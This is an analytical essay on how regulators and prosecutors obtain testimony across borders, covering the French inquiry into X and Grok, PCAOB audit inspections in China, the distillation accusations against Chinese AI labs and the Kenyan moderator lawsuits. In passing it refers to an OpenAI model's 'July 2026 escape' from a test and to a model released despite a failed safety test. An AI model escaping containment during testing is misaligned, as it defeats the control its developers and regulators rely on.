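The questioning was described as voluntary, but French law requires anyone whom the police summon during an inquiry to appear, and a prosecutor can authorise officers to bring in a person who does not. French officers can use that power only in France, so Musk and Yaccarino could ignore the summons from the United States without immediate risk, and both did. Prosecutors said that absences would not stop the investigation, according to *Elon Musk snubs Paris prosecutors' summons over X and Grok*.

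Il Sole 24 Ore's *Between Prosecution and Federal Juries* reports that the prosecutors heard X employees as witnesses. The employees were probably in France, because an xAI official later thanked the Justice Department for rejecting an attempt to compel interviews with Musk and "several employees".

On 6 May, the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who can issue arrest warrants for suspects living abroad. In a statement the next day, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed nine groups of offences, including unlawful collection of personal data and breach of the secrecy of correspondence, neither of which had been on its February list. It asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the judges could summon them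 to do this and, if they failed to appear, issue a warrant with the same legal effect as placing them under formal investigation.

French judges can send a suspect under formal investigation to trial, and a court can try and convict someone who is absent, though that person can then ask for a new trial. Musk's absence therefore cannot block the case, but the judges may have to decide it without his account. According to Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, they had apparently not acted on the request by late August, when Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

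### Durov's arrest

Brousse's section had got much further with Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, which had been ignoring French investigators' requests. In August 2024, police arrested Durov when he landed at Le Bourget airport, near Paris. After four days in custody, he was placed under formal investigation, with bail set at €5 million, and banned from leaving France.

In September Telegram changed its terms to say that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Durov said that little had changed. But the timing suggests that his arrest prompted the new terms, and if so, it got investigators records that their letters to the company had not.

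In *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, Uren (2026) saw no real chance that Musk would have been arrested as Durov was, because Durov is a French citizen and Musk is an American whose government supports him. But he also wrote that he would not advise Musk to visit Paris. French police can arrest a foreigner on French soil as easily as a citizen, although arresting Musk would have caused France far greater diplomatic problems. The more important difference is that Durov flew to France. If the judges issued a European arrest warrant, Musk might also have to avoid the rest of the EU, including the Tesla factory near Berlin.

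### The request to Washington

Prosecutors who cannot bring a witness to Paris can ask another state to question the witness at home. France and the United States have had a mutual legal assistance treaty for criminal cases since 2001. A request under it goes through these steps:

1. The French prosecutor or investigating judge describes the facts and the suspected offences, and names the people to question.
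2. The French Justice Ministry sends the request to the Office of International Affairs in the US Justice Department.
3. That office checks the request against the treaty and American law. It can ask for more detail, accept or refuse.
4. If it accepts, an American prosecutor can ask a federal judge for a subpoena to a witness who will not talk willingly.
5. The witness answers questions in the United States, and the transcript travels back through the two ministries.

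In 2013 a review panel appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request.

Either government may refuse a request that concerns a political offence, or that would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The government receiving the request decides whether it would cause such harm. If its request is refused, France can send a better one but has no court to appeal to.

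The US Justice Department refused to help in a letter dated 18 April, two days before the interviews, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X*. The letter, which the *Wall Street Journal* had seen, rejected several French requests, including some for compulsory interviews with Musk and X executives. The Paris prosecutors told Reuters that they had no knowledge of the letter, which is plausible because the department had written to the French Justice Ministry.

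Even if Washington had agreed, Musk might still have refused to answer questions. French law gives suspects the right to silence, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects witnesses from having to incriminate themselves. The US Supreme Court held in 1998 that the Fifth Amendment does not cover fear of a foreign prosecution, but in March the Paris prosecutors had given Musk a reason to fear prosecution in the United States.

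French prosecutors told the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that somebody might have staged the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) reports that a company formed by merging xAI with Musk's rocket firm SpaceX was due to list its shares in June. The employees whom the prosecutors wanted only as witnesses would probably have been more forthcoming.

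The SEC could itself question Musk about that suspicion, but getting testimony can be slow even for a domestic regulator. In September 2023 he skipped an interview in the SEC's inquiry into his purchase of Twitter shares. The SEC went to court, and a judge ordered him to testify. He then missed another scheduled interview to attend a rocket launch, and answered questions in October 2024. It is not known whether the SEC acted on the French tip.

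### Free speech and French territory

The American officials argued that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They also called the case politically charged. The French prosecutors answered that X must obey French law because it operates in France, and that French judges and prosecutors are independent of the government.

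These positions conflict less than they seem to. France has a strong claim to apply its law to posts that people in France saw and to images of people who live there, but that doesn't mean the United States must force an American to answer questions about them. The First Amendment limits the American government, including when it compels testimony for a French prosecutor.

Still, the free-speech argument fits some of the French accusations much better than others. Americans may lawfully deny the Holocaust. In 2024 the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show are a form of expression, which supports X's position on its algorithm. But the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's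 output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI.

A French request limited to the sexual images would therefore have been harder to refuse on free-speech grounds. The prosecutors may have weakened their position by investigating the algorithm, the Holocaust denial and the images together, which let Washington reject everything for reasons that apply mainly to the first two. The Justice Department could still have called a narrower request political, given the American campaign against European online rules, which had already extended to Ofcom. It might also have argued that publishing such an image differs from running the platform where a user made it.

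### Why an AI regulator usually cannot ask

France could use the treaty only because its inquiry was criminal. Breaching the EU AI Act's rules for model providers leads to an administrative fine, so the AI Office has no criminal offence to support a treaty request. The European Commission nevertheless fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, partly for denying researchers access to data. Uren thinks such fines may achieve more than the criminal case. The Commission could establish that researchers lacked access without Musk's testimony, but it might need testimony from an engineer to learn why a company released a model despite a failed test.

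If the conduct is also a crime, a regulator can pass its file to prosecutors, much as Bothorel did with his complaint. The prosecutors then decide which questions to ask, and the treaty's limits on using evidence may stop them from sharing the answers with the regulator for its own case.

The Hague Evidence Convention is of little use to a regulator. Under it, a court sends a letter of request to a central authority in another country, and a judge there questions the witness and can compel testimony if local law allows. This suits a court that wants one engineer's account of one decision. But the request must come from a judicial authority, concern a "civil or commercial" matter, and seek evidence for court proceedings that have begun or are planned. A regulator still deciding whether anything went wrong has no such proceedings. Countries also disagree on whether a regulator's lawsuit counts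 as civil, and some, including Canada and Japan, have not joined the convention.

The convention becomes useful once a regulator sues. If the FTC took an AI developer to court, the American judge could ask France to question an engineer in Paris. Using the convention would also satisfy the French blocking statute. But by then the FTC would have chosen its accusations without hearing from the engineer.

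American law offers one more route, which needs no treaty. Section 1782 of the federal judicial code lets a judge order anyone who lives or is found in the district to testify for a proceeding before a foreign "tribunal". In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the European Commission could be such a tribunal when it decides competition cases. The AI Office might argue that the Commission is also a tribunal when it enforces the AI Act, because it decides whether a developer has broken the law, and EU courts review its decisions. On that basis, the AI Office could ask a judge in San Francisco to order testimony from an OpenAI engineer about the July 2026 escape.

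The judge could refuse. American judges consider, among other things, whether the request is an attempt to get round limits in the foreign authority's own law, and the AI Office's lack of a summons power could count against it. The Justice Department could also tell the judge it objected. In the Intel case, AMD, which had complained to the Commission, asked for evidence that the Commission did not want, and the lower court refused to order it. No AI regulator seems to have tried section 1782.

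### American subpoenas to people abroad

On paper, American law offers foreign investigators generous help, and it also lets American courts reach some witnesses overseas. Section 1783 of the same code, the successor to the statute used against Harry Blackmer, lets a federal court summon an American citizen or resident from abroad if the testimony is necessary in the interest of justice. In a civil case, the court must also find that it cannot get usable testimony any other way. A witness who ignores the summons risks a contempt fine of up to $100,000, which the court can collect from the witness's property in the United States.

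Foreign citizens living abroad are outside this power. The *Saint-Gobain* ruling of 1980 concerned documents, but its objection to mailing a threat of punishment into another country applies at least as strongly to a demand for testimony. By then Congress had already let the FTC deliver its investigative demands abroad by the methods used for ordinary lawsuits, as long as American courts could have jurisdiction over the recipient. A foreign developer with many American customers easily meets that condition, but an engineer who has only ever worked in Paris may have no connection with the United States beyond an employer.

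Litigation gives an American regulator another hold, because a company that is a party to a lawsuit must produce its directors, officers and managing agents for questioning wherever they live. If they do not appear, the court can penalise the company, for instance by treating disputed facts as proved. In the FTC's imagined inquiry into the skipped safety test in Paris, its options would depend on the witness:

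| Witness | What the FTC could do |
|---|---|
| American engineer living in Paris | Ask a federal court for a summons under section 1783 |
| French head of the Paris office | Sue the developer, then require it to produce the person as a managing agent |
| French engineer in Paris | Invite them to talk, or sue and have the court use the Hague convention |
| French engineer visiting New York | Deliver an ordinary subpoena by hand |
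| French engineer who has left the company | The same as for a current engineer, but without an employer to encourage cooperation |

The French blocking statute complicates the first three rows because it applies to both asking the questions and answering them. An American engineer living in France could face a contempt fine in the United States for refusing to answer and prosecution in France for answering. The statute applies less clearly to a French engineer questioned in New York, who might still worry about being prosecuted on returning to France.

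### OpenAI's visit to Ottawa

Some companies send staff to meet a government without legal compulsion. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content, and that staff had discussed telling the police but the company had decided against it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's senior safety staff to Ottawa, where they met him and other ministers on 24 February.

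Solomon had no legal power to make them come. He said afterwards that he was disappointed because OpenAI had brought no substantial new safety measures. Within days the company wrote to him, promising to refer more cases to the police and saying that it would have reported the account under its new rules.

OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate. Canada was considering new rules for chatbots, and no government could have defended a refusal to discuss eight deaths as free speech. Nobody at the meeting was a criminal suspect, whereas Musk would have gone to Paris as one. The ministers also wanted a promise about the future, which is easier for a company to give than evidence against itself.

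An earlier summons to Ottawa had also failed, under less pressing conditions. In May 2019 a parliamentary committee, which unlike Solomon had formal powers, summoned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg to answer questions about privacy and disinformation. Facebook sent two less senior employees instead, and the committee voted to serve Zuckerberg and Sandberg with a new summons whenever they next entered Canada.

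The ministers who met OpenAI got a quick answer and a change of policy, but nobody testified under oath, and the company chose who attended. The most useful witnesses would have been the employees who had argued over whether to report the account. Canadian police investigating the shooting could have asked the United States for help questioning them about the shooter. A minister could not have made the same request to learn how OpenAI decides when to call the police, because failing to report a customer was not a crime in Canada.

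## How American audit inspectors gained access in China

For more than a decade, China refused to let American audit inspectors see Chinese accountants' files. In autumn 2022, the inspectors chose the files themselves and took testimony from witnesses they had named. They got more from the accountants than Canada's ministers did from OpenAI's staff. The case is the clearest recent example of a regulator questioning staff in a country that had long kept it out, though it did not involve AI.

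### Why the inspectors needed Chinese files

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The SEC oversees it. PCAOB inspectors review audits without redoing them. They read the working papers, in which the auditors recorded what they checked, and ask the auditors to explain their judgments. If the papers record that the auditors confirmed a bank balance, for example, the inspector looks for the bank's reply.

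Many Chinese companies list their shares in New York, and accounting firms in China and Hong Kong audit them. According to DLA Piper (2022), the Chinese authorities relied on state secrets law, among other things, to stop the PCAOB from inspecting those firms fully. Chinese rules from 2009 kept working papers on the mainland and left on-site inspections mainly to Chinese officials. In March 2020 China added Article 177 to its Securities Law. Paul Hastings' *SEC Commissioner Paul Atkins Promises Increased Enforcement of US-Listed Chinese Companies* describes the article as a ban on sharing financial information with American regulators without the approval of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC).

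The secrecy argument had some merit, since the auditor of a state oil company may well hold details of its reserves and government customers. But the rules also covered companies like Luckin Coffee, a coffee chain listed in New York, which disclosed in April 2020 that staff had invented about $300 million of sales.

### Punishing the auditors

The SEC asked the CSRC for help getting Chinese audit working papers but received little, and then tried punishing the accounting firms. In December 2012 it brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC and BDO for refusing to hand over papers on Chinese companies that it suspected of fraud. The firms answered that Chinese law forbade them to hand over the papers and that their staff could go to prison if they did.

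In January 2014 an SEC administrative judge barred the Big Four affiliates from auditing American-listed companies for six months. He had little sympathy for their dilemma, because they had registered with the PCAOB knowing that American and Chinese law conflicted. The firms appealed, then settled in February 2015. The SEC dropped the ban and each firm paid $500,000, according to International Tax Review's *Sigh of relief for Big 4 in China*. By then the CSRC had begun passing papers to the SEC, and the settlement set out a procedure for sending more through the CSRC.

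The SEC therefore got documents for particular fraud investigations, but the PCAOB still could not conduct routine inspections. The penalty had fallen on firms that could not change Chinese policy. It was also hard to use because the same firms helped audit the Chinese operations of American multinationals, and using it would have forced those companies to find other auditors.

### Threatening the listed companies

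Congress used the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 to put pressure on companies whose shares Americans were buying. Each year the PCAOB had to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevented it from fully inspecting audit firms. If it found this three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that had used the uninspected auditors. Congress later cut the period to two years.

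The PCAOB made its first finding against China in December 2021. About 170 companies were at risk according to Yiu in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records*, or around 200, including the retailer and AI developer Alibaba, according to Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) in *US PCAOB says is able to inspect firms in China*. Only the Chinese government could remove the threat, because its position had triggered it.

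Beijing began to make concessions within months. In April 2022 the CSRC proposed dropping the rule that reserved on-site inspections mainly for Chinese officials, and it began to hand over documents for three PCAOB investigations. Five of China's largest state-run companies later announced that they were leaving the New York Stock Exchange, according to Intelligize's *U.S. and China Finally Have an Audit Agreement, or Do They?* Shortly afterwards, on 26 August, the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, was cautious and said the agreement would have to be judged by its results.

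### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB would accept only complete access. It insisted on choosing the firms, audits and suspected violations without Chinese input, seeing the working papers in full, and questioning everyone involved in the audits. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), it then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November.

The American inspectors inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight audits. They deliberately included the kinds that China had previously withheld, such as audits of large state-owned companies. They added the eighth audit after one firm gave them new information on their first day. The inspectors read thousands of pages on site. They also requested two batches of documents to take away, partly to test whether the Chinese authorities would meet the deadlines. Both batches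 arrived on time.

PCAOB inspectors interviewed auditors about the files under review, much as they would in the United States. The PCAOB's investigators, who look into suspected misconduct, took formal testimony. They gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the signing, and the CSRC arranged for the witnesses to appear. Testimony finished on schedule on 11 November. The PCAOB has not given the number of witnesses, but it reported that the Chinese authorities had arranged every interview it requested. On 15 December, the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction.

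The results, published in May 2023, showed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, including all four by KPMG Huazhen and three of the four by PwC. Worldwide, PCAOB staff expected to find comparable deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they reviewed that year. Nicodemus quotes the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, as calling the inspections in China "a powerful first step toward accountability". These eight audits are too few to judge a whole country's accountants, especially since the inspectors had looked for difficult ones.

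In June 2023 a second inspection team reviewed the audits of about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing firm Didi and Tencent Music, according to Taipei Times (2023). The PCAOB also barred four auditors at a Chinese firm, Haoxin, from American audits. Williams said in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* that Haoxin had issued a clean opinion on the company Gridsum a day after taking the job, relying mainly on the previous auditor's drafts.

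### Why China agreed

The threat to delist was credible because Congress had left officials little choice. A Chinese negotiator could hope to persuade an SEC chair not to ban four accounting firms, but the 2020 law required a trading ban once the PCAOB had found that it lacked access and a set date had passed. Beijing also knew that if it granted access, the PCAOB could end the threat by reporting so. Williams credited the law with giving the PCAOB its leverage.

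China also gave up less than it might seem. The PCAOB wanted the files behind audits of American-listed companies, and any company with secrets to protect could leave the exchange, as the five state-run companies did. Audit standards require auditors to keep those files, so both sides knew roughly what was in them. An AI regulator asking why a developer released a model would find it harder to define what it wanted, because developers keep no equally standard record of that decision.

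Article 177 prohibits disclosure without the CSRC's approval, so accountants could testify without defying Chinese law once the CSRC had arranged the session. The PCAOB stressed its "direct access" to witnesses, whereas the CSRC announced that American officials would get documents through Chinese regulators and question auditors with Chinese participation and assistance. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the ambiguity probably made the agreement easier to sign.

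### What critics doubted

Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* notes that the two sides never published their agreement, so outsiders cannot check its terms. In July 2025 Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar complained that the agreement let the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some categories of information. Their letter (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025) contains no example of a withheld file. The PCAOB reported in 2022 that it received everything without redactions, though it had accepted that inspectors could only view some items, such as personal data, and not copy them.

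A more troubling possibility is that Chinese firms or officials keep sensitive matters out of the working papers before any inspector asks for them. The PCAOB's three conditions could be met even if this happened. The deficiencies that inspectors found in the audits at least suggest that the firms had not prepared perfect files for inspection.

The doubts continued in 2026. In February the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the newly appointed PCAOB board would examine whether there was "robust access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the board would also look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Inspections continued, and in October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days on the mainland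 and watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, a step beyond bringing the files to Hong Kong. No head of the board had observed an inspection on the mainland before, though an earlier chair, James Doty, had travelled to Beijing for talks on joint inspections. Logothetis also met the CSRC's chairman. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the Americans insisted they would not lower their standards in China.

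### Subpoenas to three Chinese banks

American prosecutors have also obtained orders against Chinese banks without Beijing's agreement. While investigating a Hong Kong company suspected of moving more than $100 million for a North Korean state bank, they sought records from three Chinese banks. Two had American branches and received grand jury subpoenas. The third had only correspondent accounts, which are accounts at American banks for handling dollar payments, and received a subpoena under the Patriot Act of 2001.

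The banks replied that Chinese law forbade them to answer and that the U.S. government should use mutual legal assistance instead. The government showed that its earlier requests to China for bank records had produced little. The trial judge ordered the banks to comply, held them in contempt when they did not, and fined each $50,000 a day. The D.C. Circuit upheld her rulings in July 2019, though in 1980 it had refused to enforce the FTC's subpoena to Saint-Gobain in Paris.

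The banks' connections with the United States explain much of the difference. Two had agreed to American jurisdiction when they opened branches there. For the third, Congress had expressly allowed a subpoena for records kept abroad, and if the bank refused to comply, the government could order American banks to close its dollar accounts.

The ruling gave prosecutors a right to the records, but the case was under seal and it is unclear what the banks eventually handed over. The subpoenas also concerned records of past payments, whereas the PCAOB's agreement covers repeated inspections and live witnesses, and depends on China's continuing consent. In January 2021, Congress widened the Patriot Act power to cover records of any account at a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, if the records are relevant to certain investigations, including criminal ones.

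### Standing agreements between regulators

The PCAOB had to negotiate a special arrangement for access to China, but it has signed ordinary cooperation protocols with other countries, most recently with Cyprus in December 2025. Securities regulators have gone further, with a single agreement that covers almost all of them. About 130 authorities have signed this multilateral memorandum, which the International Organization of Securities Commissions adopted in 2002.

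Under the memorandum, a regulator can ask a foreign counterpart for bank and trading records and for a person's statement. The counterpart may take the statement voluntarily or by compulsion, and under oath where its law permits. The counterpart runs the interview, but the requesting country's officials may attend and suggest questions if local law allows. An enhanced version from 2016 also covers audit working papers and requires members to be able to punish a witness who does not attend. Far fewer authorities have joined it.

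Suppose an AI developer listed in New York told investors that outside experts had tested every model before release, and the SEC suspected this was false. The SEC could use its memorandum with the French securities regulator to ask that regulator to question an engineer in Paris about whether a test was skipped. The FTC has no comparable agreement for its own inquiry into whether the developer misled customers. The AI Office could not use the SEC's memorandum either, because the memorandum covers only securities laws.

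A regulator that has signed the memorandum can still refuse a request, because the memorandum is not legally binding and allows refusal on grounds of essential national interest. The CSRC had already signed it when the SEC began asking for audit papers.

In 1978 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on obtaining information and evidence abroad in administrative matters. Each member names a central authority to receive requests, which a regulator could in principle use without any crime or lawsuit. Only about half a dozen countries have ratified the convention, including Germany, Italy and Belgium. Britain and the United States have not, so it does not cover the countries with the most evidence about AI models. A member can also refuse requests that threaten its sovereignty or security.

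The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the FTC to use its investigative powers, including demands for documents and testimony, on behalf of a foreign agency. The foreign inquiry must concern fraud, deception or conduct substantially similar to what the FTC polices. After hackers exposed the customers of the infidelity site Ashley Madison in 2015, the act helped the FTC share information with the Canadian and Australian privacy regulators.

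The AI Office could probably meet the act's definition of a foreign agency, which includes multinational bodies with investigative powers. It would have a good case if a developer had lied to customers about safety, and a weaker one if a model had escaped from a test. The FTC decides whether to help, considering the public interest and whether the other agency would help it in return. It may be reluctant, since its chair warned companies against European and British online rules in 2025. In 2020 Congress extended the act until September 2027.

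### The AI convention and the safety institutes

The newer AI agreements contain nothing similar. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed. Members agree to cooperate and to exchange relevant information about AI's effects on those matters. But the convention has no procedure for requesting evidence, no duty to question a witness and no deadline for a reply. A regulator could cite it in support of a voluntary request. Members could add a protocol on evidence, as the Budapest Convention's members did for police, but it would not bind states that had not agreed to it.

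The network of government AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, exchanges testing methods and runs joint tests of models. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's AI Office, but not China. Most institutes test models by agreement with the developers and have no power to demand records, either for themselves or for each other. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent them from sharing what they learn. The institutes could help a foreign regulator understand a test report, and perhaps tell it which questions to ask.

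### Six Chinese developers accused of distillation

American authorities now want to know what happened inside several Chinese AI laboratories. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the output of stronger ones. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes millions of requests that took billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Some requests went through resellers that hid the buyers' identity. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

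Much of the public evidence had come from the American developers. In February, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. China's commerce ministry had already rejected the accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, when its spokesperson said that the claims lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

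Logs in California can show which accounts asked Claude which questions, but only the Chinese developer's records can show whether the answers were used to train a particular model. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first R1 came out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have got the dates wrong, and DeepSeek's training records might show which.

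| Who holds the evidence | What American authorities could use | What they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Subpoena, or voluntary disclosure | Which accounts sent which prompts |
| American cloud hosts and resellers | Subpoena | Who rented access and how they paid |
| Chinese banks with dollar accounts in the United States | Patriot Act subpoena, in a criminal case | Who paid for subscriptions in bulk |
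| Alibaba | SEC inquiry or grand jury subpoena | Management papers, spending, perhaps training records |
| Chinese developers with no American business | A request to China | Little, unless Beijing agreed |
| Engineers in China | A request to China, or a subpoena if they visited the United States | Whether the outputs went into training |

Prosecutors can use the criminal tools only if they suspect a crime. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and breaking a company's terms of use is usually a matter for a civil suit. Prosecutors would have a better case over the fraudulent accounts and the evasion of access controls. Anthropic or OpenAI could also sue. If a Chinese developer took part in the suit but withheld its records, the court could treat disputed facts as proved. A developer that ignored the suit would lose by default without disclosing anything.

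Alibaba is the most exposed of the six to American regulators because its shares trade in New York. The PCAOB can inspect its auditor, but the working papers cover Alibaba's accounts, and an inspector could not demand the training data for its Qwen models. The SEC could ask about those data if it suspected that Alibaba had misled investors about how it built the models. Handing over the data would probably require the CSRC's approval under Article 177. MiniMax and Z.AI listed their shares in Hong Kong, so the 2020 law does not cover them. In any of these cases, Beijing could also issue a prohibition under Decree 835.

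American officials with no threat or agreement to rely on have had trouble even getting meetings. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王 2026), a hostile commentary on a Chinese state-run site, reports that they could not meet some of China's leading technology companies. The commission had recommended tighter controls on technology exports the year before, so the companies had little to gain from a meeting.

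The US could threaten to cut off access to American chips. In June, the US government held off putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on a trade blacklist, to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). But on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms using advanced American chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

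That loss might matter to Moonshot as much as a New York listing mattered to Alibaba in 2022. But under the audit law, China could end the threat of delisting by letting inspectors in. Washington does not appear to have offered Chinese developers chips in exchange for their training records, and its stated aim is to keep the chips from them. A developer that expects to lose access whatever it discloses has no reason to answer, and the Chinese ministry that would have to approve a deal denies that there is anything to investigate.

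## Data labellers in Kenya and AI founders held in China

Some people who know how a developer trained a model, such as data labellers, were never its employees. One of the best-documented labelling firms is Sama, a San Francisco company with a major hub in Nairobi (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). Sama worked there for OpenAI and for Meta, the owner of Facebook.

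### Who wrote the instructions

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. Most of what outsiders know about the work comes from Billy Perrigo's January 2023 investigation in *TIME*, which drew on internal documents and four workers who spoke anonymously. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the roughly three dozen workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

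Sama employed and paid the workers and arranged their counselling. OpenAI decided what they should label and received the results. When *TIME* asked about conditions, OpenAI said that pay and mental health support were Sama's responsibility.

In February 2022 Sama collected images for OpenAI, some of them illegal to possess in the United States. The companies later disagreed about whether OpenAI had asked for the illegal ones. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only in extra instructions, after the work had begun. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI eight months early. To find out which account was right, an investigator would need the messages from both companies, and preferably testimony from whoever in Nairobi read the instructions.

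Meta had a similar arrangement with Sama, which hired content moderators to judge posts against Facebook's written rules, much as labellers judge text against a developer's categories. The moderators worked in Facebook's own software (Nothias 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*), so Meta probably held the record of each decision, while Sama held the employment files.

### The suits against Meta

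Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated content for Sama, sued Sama, Meta and Meta's Irish subsidiary in Kenya's labour court in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking and unreasonable working conditions. In March 2023 more than 180 moderators brought a second suit. They had lost their jobs when Meta closed its hub at Sama, and they accused Meta of telling its next contractor not to hire them.

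Meta argued that it had no presence in Kenya, "real or virtual", and that Sama was the employer. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's suit. In April another judge rejected the same objection in the moderators' suit. He considered that it did not matter whether the alleged violations happened in a physical or virtual space in Kenya.

Meta appealed against both rulings and lost on 20 September 2024, according to Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, had relied on *Brecknell*, the Canadian ruling on virtual presence that also features in the OVHcloud dispute. The Court of Appeal did not adopt that reasoning, but held that whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators were questions of fact for a full trial. Meta must face trial in Kenya, but can still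 argue that Kenyan law does not apply to it.

Gakeri had ruled that Motaung needed permission to serve Meta outside Kenya, and granted it only in January 2024, twenty months after the suit began. Court-ordered mediation between Meta and the dismissed moderators failed in 2023. A speaker quoted by Tech Policy Press accused Sama and Meta of violating orders to keep paying the moderators, but in December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. The Court of Appeal later set aside orders on working conditions because the judge had issued final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. Meta then announced that it would appeal to the Supreme Court, and the labour court declined to pause the case, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*.

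In April 2026, nearly four years after Motaung sued, the labour court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to attend cross-examination. It could do so because Meta had filed a sworn statement from her. The moderators call the statement misleading, particularly its claim that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The court would struggle to punish O'Hanlon if she stayed abroad, but it could give her statement little weight. A company that wants a foreign court to believe its evidence therefore has some reason to produce the witness. No report of her appearing had emerged by early December.

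In a third suit, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of amplifying hate speech during the war in Tigray. According to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, the High Court accepted the case in April 2025 because Facebook's review centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it in December 2022. Meta told the court that its contractor, Sama, stopped the work three months later. If the petitioners had waited until the summer of 2023, Meta would have had a much better argument that the court could not hear the case.

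### The petition to parliament

In July 2023 four former labellers who had worked on ChatGPT petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate how Sama had treated them and to regulate the outsourcing of harmful work. Nobody has sued OpenAI in Kenya over that work in the way the moderators sued Meta. Kenya's constitution gives parliamentary committees the High Court's powers to summon witnesses and compel documents. A committee could use these powers on Sama's managers in Nairobi, but OpenAI's staff in San Francisco could ignore a summons as safely as Mark Zuckerberg ignored one from a Canadian parliamentary committee.

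The petition does not seem to have led to a public finding against OpenAI or to a new law. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for investigations into the companies and tighter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

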